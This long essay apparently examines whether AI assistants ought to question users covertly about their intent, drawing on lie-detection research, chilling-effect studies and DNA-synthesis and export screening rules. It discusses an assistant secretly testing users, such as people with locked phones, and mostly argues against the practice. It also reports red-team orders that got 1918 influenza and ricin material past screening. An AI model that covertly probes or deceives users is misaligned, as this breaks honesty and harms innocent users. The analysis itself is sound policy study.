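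Public opinion on reporting users is more favourable than the angriest reactions suggest. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed in the middle of a long blog post about mental health that it scanned conversations and might refer threats to the police. That placement probably made the reaction worse. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, a story by Al-Sibai on the news site Futurism, shows that some people were furious, but not how many.

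A shooting in Canada made the opposite complaint more prominent. Seven months before the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the suspect but hadn't told the police, because it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. In March 2026, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should make AI companies report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Of these, 32% wanted companies to report even potentially illegal activity, while 45% wanted them to report only illegal activity.

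A large majority in the poll supported some duty to report, but most of them set a threshold that is hard to apply. A company reading a conversation about a locked phone rarely knows whether anything illegal is happening. The poll also took place soon after a mass shooting, and its questions were about reporting users, not questioning them. Someone might want OpenAI to call the police about a planned attack and still object to a chatbot that quietly tests people who have forgotten a passcode.

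Fear of being reported can discourage harmless users too. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes interviews with women who had used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government might see sensitive conversations, including ones about abortion, and one thought that certain prompts might be "red flags". Others expected the chatbots to treat such conversations normally or with extra care. If an assistant asked one of the worried women why she wanted to know about abortion pills, it would probably confirm her fears, even if it asked only to find out whether she needed medical help.

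BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports a survey by the chatbot company ChatOn in which more than half of respondents avoided sharing sensitive personal details. That figure doesn't separate fear of the police from ordinary caution about hackers, employers or advertising.

Better evidence that monitoring changes behaviour predates chatbots. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored internet use. According to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorist groups and their techniques then fell by nearly 30%. The Brennan Center cites an analysis that found a smaller effect on Google, a 5% drop in American searches for terms such as "dirty bomb" and "CIA".

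The two figures measure different things, and interest in a news topic can fall for other reasons. But both studies recorded what people did, which makes them more persuasive than surveys of what people say they would do. Both studies also concern the discovery of a hidden practice, so they are relevant to what might happen if users learned that an assistant had been testing them. However, a state security agency can do far more to someone than a chatbot that gives a shorter answer, unless the chatbot's developer passes the conversation to the police.

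A fall in sensitive questions doesn't show who has stopped asking. Some of the missing Wikipedia readers may have been dangerous, but an encyclopedia article on terrorism mostly attracts students, journalists and people who have just watched the news. If questions about locked phones and tracking apps fell by 30%, the reason could be that stalkers had gone elsewhere or that victims were afraid of looking suspicious. A developer might assume the first when victims had in fact stopped asking how to find the trackers on their own phones.

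## Experiments on interviewing people who may be lying

Discouraging some harmless users might be justified if intent probes reliably exposed people who mean harm. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well interviewers recognise lies. Most people do little better than chance, although some ways of asking questions seem to help.

### How well people recognise a lie

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they leaned towards believing people.

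In the invented example of 1,000 people with locked phones, suppose the 20 harmful people all lie and the 980 harmless ones all tell the truth. An average judge would catch about 9 liars and wrongly accuse about 382 honest people, which would do far more harm than good. A verdict of "lying" would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so it would hardly change the odds that someone is harmful.

The 54% figure also depends on the share of statements that are lies, which is usually half in these experiments. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. If only 2% of statements were lies, the same judges would be right about 61% of the time, because they are better at recognising truths than lies. Someone who believed every statement would be right 98% of the time but would not detect any lies.

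*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people are poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give off few useful ones. It finds that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). An assistant that picked up this habit would distrust users who explain themselves badly.

Timothy Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) supports the idea that useful signs of lying are scarce. Luke used computer simulations to examine research on cues to deception (behaviours that may differ between liars and honest people) and concluded that many published differences could be greatly exaggerated. A small study will usually detect a weak cue only when chance makes it look strong. If journals mostly publish studies that find a difference, the average published difference will be too large.

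UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes a study of public appeals, some of them made by murderers. The psychologist ten Brinke and colleagues found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" together predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. The findings didn't hold up when ten Brinke tested them on new appeals.

### The airport trial

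The best result for screening by conversation comes from a study in airports, *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015), which tested a method called Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE).

A CCE interview sounds like small talk. The security agent first puts the passenger at ease and notes how they normally speak. The agent then asks open questions that are hard to predict, and the answers commit the passenger to a particular story. Next, the agent asks about something the passenger should know if the story is true. In *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, Bower gives the example of someone who claims to have studied at Oxford. The agent could ask how to get from the train station to the university by public transport. Liars tend to become less talkative and less informative after a few such questions. After three rounds, the agent either clears the passenger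 or selects them for further checks.

The older method, "suspicious signs", uses the same list of questions for everyone. Agents focus less on the answers than on behaviour and appearance, such as sweating, agitation or unsuitable clothing.

The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents to two weeks of CCE training, and all but two passed. Over eight months, 204 mock passengers tried to get past agents at major European airports with false stories about their backgrounds. Each had a week to research the story and practise telling it. They earned about $95 for taking part and twice that if they fooled the agent. The agents met only one mock passenger for every 1,000 genuine ones, so they couldn't succeed by suspecting everyone.

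CCE agents detected 66% of the mock passengers, while agents using suspicious signs detected less than 5%. The interviews lasted about three minutes with either method. In a presentation of the results, Ormerod and Dando report that CCE's detection rate was 63% early in the trial and 74% later.

False alarms are harder to assess because nobody knows how many of the genuine passengers who were flagged were lying. Bower reports that agents flagged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers with either method. Suppose the fraction was half of 1%. With 100 mock passengers for every 100,000 genuine ones, CCE agents would catch 66 mock passengers and flag 500 genuine ones, so about one flagged person in nine would be a mock passenger. With the older method, about one in a hundred would be. Real attackers are far rarer than the mock passengers were, so almost everyone CCE flagged at a real airport would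 still be harmless.

The psychologist Mark Frank told Bower that the audio recordings can't show whether body language also gave the liars away. He also pointed out that the mock passengers risked neither arrest nor public shame, so they may have behaved differently from real attackers. Ormerod and Dando market CCE through a company, so independent replication is especially desirable.

Passengers apparently didn't mind the questions. In *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening*, Dando and Ormerod (2020) surveyed 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, 60 for each interview method, immediately after their interviews.

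| | CCE | Suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 10 | 27 |
| Words spoken by the passenger | 203 | 26 |
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Acceptability (out of 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Would recommend the airline (out of 10) | 8.6 | 6.2 |

The difference in acceptability was too small to be statistically reliable, but passengers clearly enjoyed CCE more, even though it drew much more personal information from them. Dando and Ormerod think the method works partly because it is informal.

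The informality also hid the purpose from some people. One passenger was unsure whether the conversation had been a security check, and another objected to questions about their history. But most people at an airport security desk know they are being checked, even if they don't realise what a friendly question is for. Someone asking a chatbot about a phone has no such warning, so the passengers' good humour is weak evidence that users would accept questions that test them without telling them.

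### Unexpected questions about plans

CCE tests whether people are telling the truth about themselves, but an assistant more often needs to know what someone is going to do. Psychologists call a stated plan that the person doesn't mean to carry out a false intention. Someone who really means to go shopping has probably pictured the trip and thought about the order of the shops, while someone using shopping as a cover story may have prepared only a description of it. Questions about the planning should therefore be harder for the liar to answer.

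In *True and false intentions* (2013), Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues interviewed 70 people about their plans. The honest participants planned to buy gifts at a shopping centre. The liars planned to leave a memory stick of illegal material on a shop shelf there, and prepared a cover story about shopping. The two groups gave equally long and detailed answers when asked what they intended to do, but the honest participants said much more when asked how they had planned it.

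Later results have been mixed. In the table, "large", "medium" and "small" describe the size of a difference relative to the normal variation between people. By convention, they mean about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations.

| Study | People | Questions about the intention | Questions about the planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmelink and colleagues, 2012 | 86 | Liars gave more detail on general questions (medium), and the same on the main event | No difference |
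| Sooniste and colleagues, 2013 | 70 | No difference | Liars gave less detail (large) |
| Bogaard and colleagues, 2019 | 77 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Warmelink and colleagues asked people about their travel plans in *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012). Questions about planning did not distinguish liars from honest people, but liars gave less detail about transport, a medium effect. In a 2016 experiment in which 232 people planned in groups, Sooniste and others found that honest people gave more detail than liars in answer to both expected and unexpected questions, with medium effects. The liars in each group also contradicted one another more when the questions were unexpected.

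Even a large effect is a poor basis for judging one person. If liars' and truth-tellers' answers follow bell curves 0.8 standard deviations apart, the best possible cut-off classifies about 66% of people correctly when half are lying. For a medium effect, the figure is 60%.

*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) reports the least encouraging result. The liars planned to install a virus on a university computer but claimed to be working on a presentation, while the honest participants planned to install presentation software. A researcher posing as an IT employee stopped each participant in the computer room and asked five questions about their intentions and five about their planning, such as which part of the presentation was hardest to plan.

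The participants found the planning questions more surprising and difficult. Yet the liars' answers to them contained an average of 7.1 details, compared with 5.2 for honest people, and raters found the two groups about equally plausible. The difference in detail wasn't statistically reliable after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. But an interviewer who treated a lack of detail as suspicious would have tended to suspect the wrong people. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that some honest participants struggled because the topic of their presentation was unfamiliar. They also acknowledge that their study, like earlier ones, may have been too small to detect modest differences.

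Another problem with the phone example is that a stalker who claims to own the phone is lying about ownership, but he really does intend to get into it. He has probably thought about which model it is, when he will have it and what he will do if the first method fails, so he could answer questions about planning convincingly.

### Reading answers instead of hearing them

An interviewer who asks good questions may still misjudge the answers. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had 60 students move box files between buildings on a university campus and another 60 pretend to have done so. Interviewers asked predictable questions, unexpected questions about planning, or unexpected questions about places and times, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door.

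The interviewers judged honesty no better than chance, whichever questions they used. People who later read the transcripts did better with the unexpected questions, especially those about places and times. This is mildly encouraging for an assistant, which only ever has a transcript. Ormerod helped invent CCE, which also uses unexpected questions, so hostility towards the idea is unlikely to explain the disappointing result for live interviewers.

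Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute over how well such methods work in general. A meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for interviews that make lying mentally harder, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that the 71% figure combined statistical formulas applied to coded transcripts, which were right 78% of the time, with human judges, who were right 62% of the time. Ten Brinke's experience shows that a formula that works on one set of cases can fail on the next, and this risk applies to an assistant too, though it may seem well placed to use one.

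Two experiments used computers to ask the questions. In *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics*, 20 people answered questions under a false identity and 20 under their own. Each group made two errors in 240 answers to expected questions. On unexpected questions, the liars made 82 errors in 240 answers and the honest people made five. For instance, someone who has memorised a false date of birth may be unable to say at once which star sign goes with it. The gap is large, but the test needs questions whose correct answers the examiner knows. An assistant doesn't know who owns the phone, so it can't check answers about the owner.

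Dando, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Sorting Insiders From Co-Workers*, ran an experiment that was closer to a text chat. Sixty people spent a day investigating organised crime in a simulated office. The researchers secretly paid about a quarter of them to leak information. Everyone then heard about a security breach and typed answers to 56 questions. They could not skip any or go back.

The leakers took almost 12 minutes on average, while the others took less than six. When asked to describe their duties, leakers gave about one useful piece of information and their colleagues gave about four. Asking the same question twice mostly failed to expose the leakers, because their answers were usually consistent. Comparing their answers with computer logs and video worked better. This suggests that an assistant would learn more by checking a story against independent evidence than by asking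 about the phone again later.

The study compared people the researchers already knew to be guilty or innocent, so it doesn't report how many innocent employees the method would flag. A slow, short answer is also much easier to explain in ordinary life. For example, the owner of a locked phone may be typing on a borrowed one while cooking dinner.

### Hiding what the interviewer wants to know

These methods are designed to make lying difficult. Another line of research is about preventing people from working out which information matters. It is the most relevant to leakage because it examines what interviewees infer from the questions.

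The best-known approach is named after Hanns Scharff, who interrogated Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War. Scharff was friendly, told long stories that made him seem to know everything already, and rarely pressed for information. He made claims for prisoners to confirm or correct instead of asking questions. When a prisoner told him something new, he acted as if he already knew it.

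Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and colleagues turned these habits into the Scharff technique and compared it with direct questioning. Participants played informants who knew something about a planned attack and had reasons to reveal only part of it. The technique generally drew out more new information than direct questioning did. Participants interviewed this way also found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted to learn, and tended to underestimate how much they had revealed.

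This supports the earlier concern that asking "Is it your own phone or a relative's?" shows a stalker what matters. But copying Scharff would hardly help an assistant. If it said, "You've forgotten your own passcode, I take it?", the executor would correct it, but a stalker would only have to say yes to the cover story it had supplied. Scharff wanted facts that his prisoners had, whereas the assistant is trying to find out whether a person is dangerous. It also couldn't honestly pretend to know all about the user already. The Méndez Principles ban partial truths, which would rule out much of what Scharff did.

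David Neequaye, Timothy Luke and colleagues have studied how interviewees decide what to reveal. In their account, people consider what they stand to gain or lose by revealing each piece of information, and cooperate on some points while holding back on others. They use the interviewer's questions to work out what the interviewer wants to know. An interviewee may therefore be open about everything except the one subject they learned was sensitive from a question.

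For an assistant, this means a user's general frankness is a poor guide to their honesty about the point that matters. The stalker may accurately give the phone's model, its software version and the error message on the screen, then lie about whose phone it is. The experiments on interviewers' aims used role-play, often with informants who had something to trade. They support the claim that questions reveal information, but don't measure how much a chatbot user would learn from a particular question.

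### Friendly and accusatory interviews

An accusatory interviewer assumes guilt, controls the conversation and presses for a confession, while an information-gathering interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and treats the person as a source of facts. Christian Meissner and colleagues reviewed research on both methods in 2014. They found that accusatory methods got confessions from both guilty and innocent people, while information-gathering methods produced more true confessions and fewer false ones.

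Confessions are rare in conversations about locked phones, but presuming guilt does the most harm when nearly everyone is innocent. A later experiment by Sooniste and colleagues is closer to the problem of intent. Some participants planned a protest, while others planned to install malicious software and claimed to be planning the protest. An information-gathering interview drew more detail from both groups than a standard one, and the extra detail made it easier to tell the groups apart. None of this research shows that a probe has to be undisclosed to work.

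### What changes in a text chat

An assistant in a text chat can't see a user sweat or look away, but those signs were nearly useless in the airport study. It can ask everyone the same question in the same tone, and read each answer without having to think of the next question at the same time.

It matters more that the assistant lacks the identity information an airport agent has. The agent can see the passenger's passport and ticket, and can send them for further checks. Many of CCE's questions work because the passenger has claimed a university, an employer or a home town that the agent can ask about. A chatbot user may have claimed only to own a phone. Asking for a life story to test would demand far more from an honest owner than the request seems to justify.

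The mock passengers also had only one chance, so if they stumbled over the bus route in Oxford, they couldn't leave the desk, look it up and return as somebody else. A chatbot user can do that by opening a new conversation, and will already know one of the questions. CCE depends on surprise, which would then be lost unless the assistant could keep inventing good questions about the same small claim.

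Preparation alone doesn't defeat a good interview. The mock passengers had a week to rehearse, and CCE still caught most of them, but they had to answer the follow-up questions on the spot. Someone using a chatbot can stop for an hour before answering, and nobody can tell whether they are inventing a story or doing something unrelated. The extra time that exposed the office leakers would therefore reveal very little in a chat.

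Another AI could remove most of the remaining difficulty for a liar. It would supply the bus route and the star sign as soon as the user pasted in the question. None of the experiments gave liars this help, so the published detection rates are probably too high for a determined user. They may be more accurate for someone who lies on impulse without preparing.

When the assistant has evidence, checking answers against it is harder to defeat. If a user asks the assistant to test a company's network security, it may be able to look for a signed authorisation or compare the stated target with the systems it can access. A second AI could write a convincing account of the job, but it couldn't change records the company controls.

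## How sellers of dangerous goods question their customers

Companies that make DNA to order also ask customers what they plan to do with it, but they can check much of the reply against outside records. A laboratory sends the company the sequence of chemical letters it wants and receives the DNA by post. Nearly all orders are for harmless purposes, such as vaccine development and medical testing, but a skilled person could use the same service to build a dangerous virus. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), cites an estimate by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that about 30,000 people worldwide could assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

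An order often doesn't reveal whether the customer is legitimate. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out that legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens. A company that refused all orders for these sequences would obstruct the people developing treatments.

### From order to decision

*Screening State of Play* uses 18 interviews with DNA companies and others in the trade to describe the usual procedure. The company confirms who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation it trusts, while software compares the order with sequences from known pathogens. If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order and contacts the customer. The company then fills the order or cancels it.

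The software finds the closest known match for each stretch of the ordered sequence. A stretch that most closely matches a regulated pathogen or toxin is a "sequence of concern", unless it also occurs in an unregulated organism. This exception keeps the software from flagging the many orders that contain genes shared by dangerous and harmless microbes.

Two government documents set out the questioning in detail: *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

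| Step | US guidance, 2023 | UK guidance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company verifies every customer | The same, with an update at least every 18 months |
| Purpose | The company asks after a match | Every customer states a purpose, and the company asks for more after a match |
| Evidence | For example, internal approval of the research, publications or a grant number | For example, publications or the name of a biosafety officer, plus proof of official notification or a licence for certain pathogens |
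| If doubts remain | No sale, and the company contacts the FBI | No sale, and the company contacts the Metropolitan Police |
| Records | At least three years | At least three years |

The follow-up question is openly a test of the customer's intent. HHS wants companies to tell customers when an order contains a sequence of concern, and the order stays pending until the customer has shown a legitimate use. The customer therefore knows why the question was asked and what depends on the answer. The item ordered triggers the question, so a professor who orders part of the Ebola virus has to answer just as a stranger would. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found that several recent standards likewise require identity checks for everyone but questions about use only for flagged orders.

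Sellers usually need more than a plausible answer. In its *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), HHS explains that a record of internal approval may establish legitimacy by itself, while weaker evidence, such as an institutional affiliation, needs support. But HHS also tells companies to collect "one or more" items from a list that includes the proposed use, which a lenient company could take as permission to accept a single plausible sentence about that use.

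HHS illustrates the process with invented cases. In one, a woman who does biology as a hobby orders DNA to her home address, and part of the order matches a plant virus. She tells the company she hadn't known about the match because she had generated the sequences for a data-storage experiment. The company offers to send everything except the matching parts if she can't provide more detail. She sends a research plan, journal articles about her work and a newspaper cutting about her part in a biology competition, and the company ships the whole order.

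The company first offers a safe completion and tells the customer what it left out and how to get the rest. The executor with the locked phone would have kept his photographs if an assistant had been equally open with him.

In another case, a biologist offers laboratory material to a colleague, who gives a home address. The biologist asks why, and the colleague says it is because of a move to another university. The biologist finds the appointment on the new university's website and sends the material to the laboratory there. Because the biologist could check the explanation, there was no need to judge whether it sounded sincere, which people do only slightly better than chance.

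### American rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a stricter DNA screening policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

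Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the records include interactions with customers, so a researcher's replies to follow-up questions will stay on file. Once fully in force, the new rules will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance.

The penalties give institutions a reason to supervise the people they vouch for. A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and a ban on new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

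The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so the hobbyist in HHS's example could still buy from a supplier that asks no questions. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that would cover every supplier. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's role depends on funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, reports that experts broadly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt also approved, but expected the change to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, the staff who oversee hazardous research at universities and companies.

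### What false alarms cost

A false alarm occurs when a company flags a harmless sequence that resembles a dangerous one, or a dangerous sequence ordered by a researcher who means no harm. An expert can often resolve the first kind by examining the sequence, but the second requires talking to the researcher.

*Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* summarises public comments on the US guidance. Many respondents said that manually reviewing false positives was the greatest cost of screening, because it takes expert staff. Most comments did not describe the overall burden as excessive, although screening has become a larger share of an order's cost as DNA has got cheaper.

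Checking customers is fairly cheap. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours mandatory screening, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and AI assistance reduced this to $1.18. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites an earlier figure of £0.95 per order for longer pieces of DNA. That estimate may be low because it spreads the cost over orders that needed no follow-up.

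These figures don't measure the effort and delay customers face. A university scientist may only have to forward an approval letter, but the hobbyist had to assemble a small portfolio. A pending order can hold up an experiment, and some honest customers may give up without being counted if the company records only refusals.

Governments and companies have several ways to reduce this burden. HHS encourages customers who know that an order contains a sequence of concern to send proof of their legitimacy with it. DSIT lets companies reuse a customer's information for repeat orders. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024), as revised in September 2024, allowed suppliers to skip the legitimacy check for sequences that matched a regulated pathogen but posed no known risk. This last measure probably helps honest customers most, because it removes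 questions that had no safety purpose.

Even a question that is easy to answer needs some justification when nearly everyone who answers it is harmless. IFP reports that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so as far as anyone knows, no customer whom a company has questioned has done this. Defenders of screening point to how much harm an attack could do. In an analysis that IFP cites, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. With no attacks on record, any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of one.

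The same reasoning gives less support for questioning a user about a locked phone. Stalking is much more common than biological attack, but each case does far less damage than a pandemic, so harmless users have less reason to put up with repeated checks.

### Whether the screening works

In the best-known test, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of MIT placed disguised orders with DNA companies in October 2023 and obtained genetic material for the 1918 influenza virus and the toxin ricin. They concluded that "nearly all" the screening practices in use had failed to reject the orders, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Esvelt writes in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that getting the material was surprisingly easy, even from companies that check orders for hazards.

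This alarming result is mainly evidence about the software. If a disguised order doesn't produce a match, the company has no reason to ask what it is for, so the test doesn't measure how well the questions work when a company asks them. It does show that a good question is useless if nothing prompts the company to ask it. An assistant that questions only suspicious-sounding requests has the same weakness.

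IFP mentions a 2025 study that also found inadequate screening. It acknowledges that the study's methods are fiercely debated, but says several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. IFP's writers also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office without having to answer any questions. One delivery can't show how common this is, but both customer screening and sequence screening clearly failed in this case.

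Newer evidence about the customer checks is more encouraging. In the study that IFP cites for the cost of reviews, AI-assisted screening was at least as accurate as human screening. Screening includes looking up publications, affiliations and sanctions lists, which suits a language model well. But it is easier to find out that a customer works at a university than what they will do with a delivery.

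*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that a malicious customer may work at a legitimate institution or pose as a qualified researcher. The company may expose an impostor by contacting the institution, but an insider's documents would all be genuine, because the insider has a real job, a publication record and perhaps an approval for another project.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* outlines a fuller test, in which a team would invent customer profiles as well as sequences and send them through companies' normal ordering systems. This could show how often a false explanation succeeds, a figure also missing from the research on chatbots. No results appear to be public yet.

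### Explosives and exports

Shops that sell chemicals can tell less about a buyer from the item ordered than DNA companies can. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 covers substances that have ordinary uses, some of them in farming, but can also go into homemade explosives. The public can't buy the most tightly restricted ones without a licence, and some countries don't issue licences. Business customers have to state the intended use, and the seller considers whether that use fits the customer's trade.

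Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The regulation's grounds for suspicion include a customer who seems unclear about the intended use or can't explain it plausibly. DSIT describes suspicious DNA customers in almost the same words.

A vague answer is a stronger warning sign from a scientist ordering part of a pathogen than from someone buying a chemical. The scientist should know what the order is for, whereas a person buying a chemical for a neighbour may have no idea. The European regulation allows for this by telling sellers to consider all the circumstances. A phone owner is more like the person buying for a neighbour, since there is little to know about owning a phone and a short or puzzled answer is normal.

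The European regulation may require the garden-supply chain mentioned earlier to ask a business customer what it will use certain fertilisers for, but OpenAI's ban seems to stop the chain's chatbot from asking. The chain could put the question on its order form instead, where customers would be less surprised to see it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security administers export rules for goods that have both commercial and military uses, and it publishes a list of "red flags". One is a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, such as advanced computers for a small bakery. Another is a buyer's reluctance to discuss how they will use the product.

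An exporter can generally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the exporter has to inquire further and should not go ahead until it has resolved the concern. The bureau also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. A company that avoids learning the truth this way can still be liable, and the avoidance may count against it.

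Under OpenAI's policy, the assistant presumes good intentions, as an exporter may when nothing looks wrong. But an exporter who sees an ambiguous warning sign has to ask about it, while the assistant is not allowed to ask questions in order to decide whether to refuse. The bureau can demand more because exporters can request documents and wait for them, whereas an assistant that asked would usually get only another sentence from the user.

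### What sellers publish and what they hide

The questions and warning signs are public in all three systems. For DNA orders, the warning signs in HHS's companion guide include a proposed use that doesn't match the customer's job, a request to pay in cash, and a request for delivery to a home address. Anyone planning to misuse DNA can read the list and avoid the obvious mistakes.

Letting dishonest customers read the requirements is a tolerable loss, because knowing that a company wants an approved research plan doesn't get them an approval. Publishing the requirements also helps honest customers, who can use a laboratory address and attach their documents. The red flags probably catch mostly careless people, while the required documents do more to stop those who have prepared.

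Governments are much more protective of the hazard lists. The names of regulated pathogens are public, but HHS considers it dangerous in itself to collect all known harmful sequences, because that would gather scattered knowledge in one place. The department tells makers of benchtop machines not to store such a collection in a form users could extract, and suggests cryptographic screening to protect the contents of orders.

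*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the sequence a customer orders can be valuable intellectual property, and that companies often promise by contract not to share it. A company that sent its customers' orders to an outside service for checking could break that promise.

SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a Swiss foundation, addresses both problems. The company's computer divides an order into short pieces and disguises each one with a temporary secret. Several servers then apply their own parts of a second secret, which no single server holds in full. The company's computer removes the temporary disguise, leaving a code for each piece, and the service compares these codes with codes made in the same way from hazardous sequences. The company learns whether there is a match but doesn't see the list, and the service doesn't see the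 order.

A customer who gets a follow-up question about an order learns that part of it is on the list, and no cryptography can prevent this. A user learns something similar when an assistant explains eleven laboratory steps and questions the twelfth. The DNA companies accept this leak but limit its usefulness. They have the customer's name and address and keep a record, and repeated suspicious orders could lead to a visit from the FBI. A chatbot user, by contrast, can often reword a question twenty times without consequences.

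IFP is more worried about attackers learning which companies don't screen. It cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars were equipped. IFP wants attackers to be similarly unsure which DNA companies screen, so it opposes public lists of those that do.

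IFP also modelled how an attacker would fare as more companies screened. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, because an attacker could still easily find one that didn't. The benefit rose quickly once the share passed 50% to 60%, and IFP recommends a target of 80%. These thresholds depend on assumptions about how attackers behave, so they are rough guides at best.

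The US and British governments have chosen more openness than IFP would like. According to CITI Program, the US health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers under the new policy. DSIT asks British companies that follow its guidance to say so on their websites. Both measures may help an attacker rule out some companies, but researchers who must buy from approved suppliers need to know which ones are approved.

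Not disclosing which companies screen is also easier to defend than asking a question that secretly tests the customer. Like keeping the date of a police raid secret, it leaves attackers uncertain without giving any customer a misleading reason for a question.

### What a chatbot lacks

An assistant can explain why it asks a question as easily as a DNA company can. It can also ask everyone who wants to bypass a passcode the same question, including people who mention nothing suspicious. The rest of the company's system is harder for an assistant to copy.

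One difference is how much the request reveals about intent. IFP and its partners compared more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, including the sale of pipettes. They preferred to intervene at the sale of DNA, partly because a DNA sequence reveals far more about a buyer's intentions than ordinary laboratory equipment does. A question about a locked phone is more like an order for pipettes, since almost anyone might have a reason to ask it.

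Sellers also have more time to check a customer than an assistant has to check a user. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes checks when a customer opens an account, when they place an order and after the software flags something. The company can hold the parcel throughout. An assistant can't take information back once it has given it. It can withhold its answer, but it usually has nobody to examine a document in the meantime, and few people would wait two days to learn how to reset a phone.

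DNA companies also know who their customers are and can often ask a university or employer to confirm it. A chatbot may have only an email address, and even the identity checks used for security work wouldn't show whose phone it is. HHS tells DNA companies to ask for professional rather than personal information where possible. Questions about the phone can't be limited in this way, because the relevant facts may concern a marriage, a death or a stay in hospital. Keeping the replies for eight years, which would be reasonable for a pathogen order, would be intrusive when someone has forgotten a passcode.

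A company that remains suspicious can also report the order to the government. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes an arrangement in which companies detect suspicious orders, refuse them and report them where appropriate, while governments investigate, so the company doesn't have to discover what the customer intended. An assistant that doubts a phone owner usually has nobody to refer the case to, because the doubt is far too slight for the police.

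Customers of DNA companies have some protection against mistakes, but less than a formal right of appeal would give them. HHS and DSIT describe follow-up questions and further evidence, but neither sets up an independent body to hear complaints. The hobbyist got her order because the company let her answer before it decided. An assistant can do the same for a user, but it usually can't check the user's second explanation any more than the first.

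For some requests, the assistant can send the user to an organisation that is able to check, such as Apple in the executor's case.
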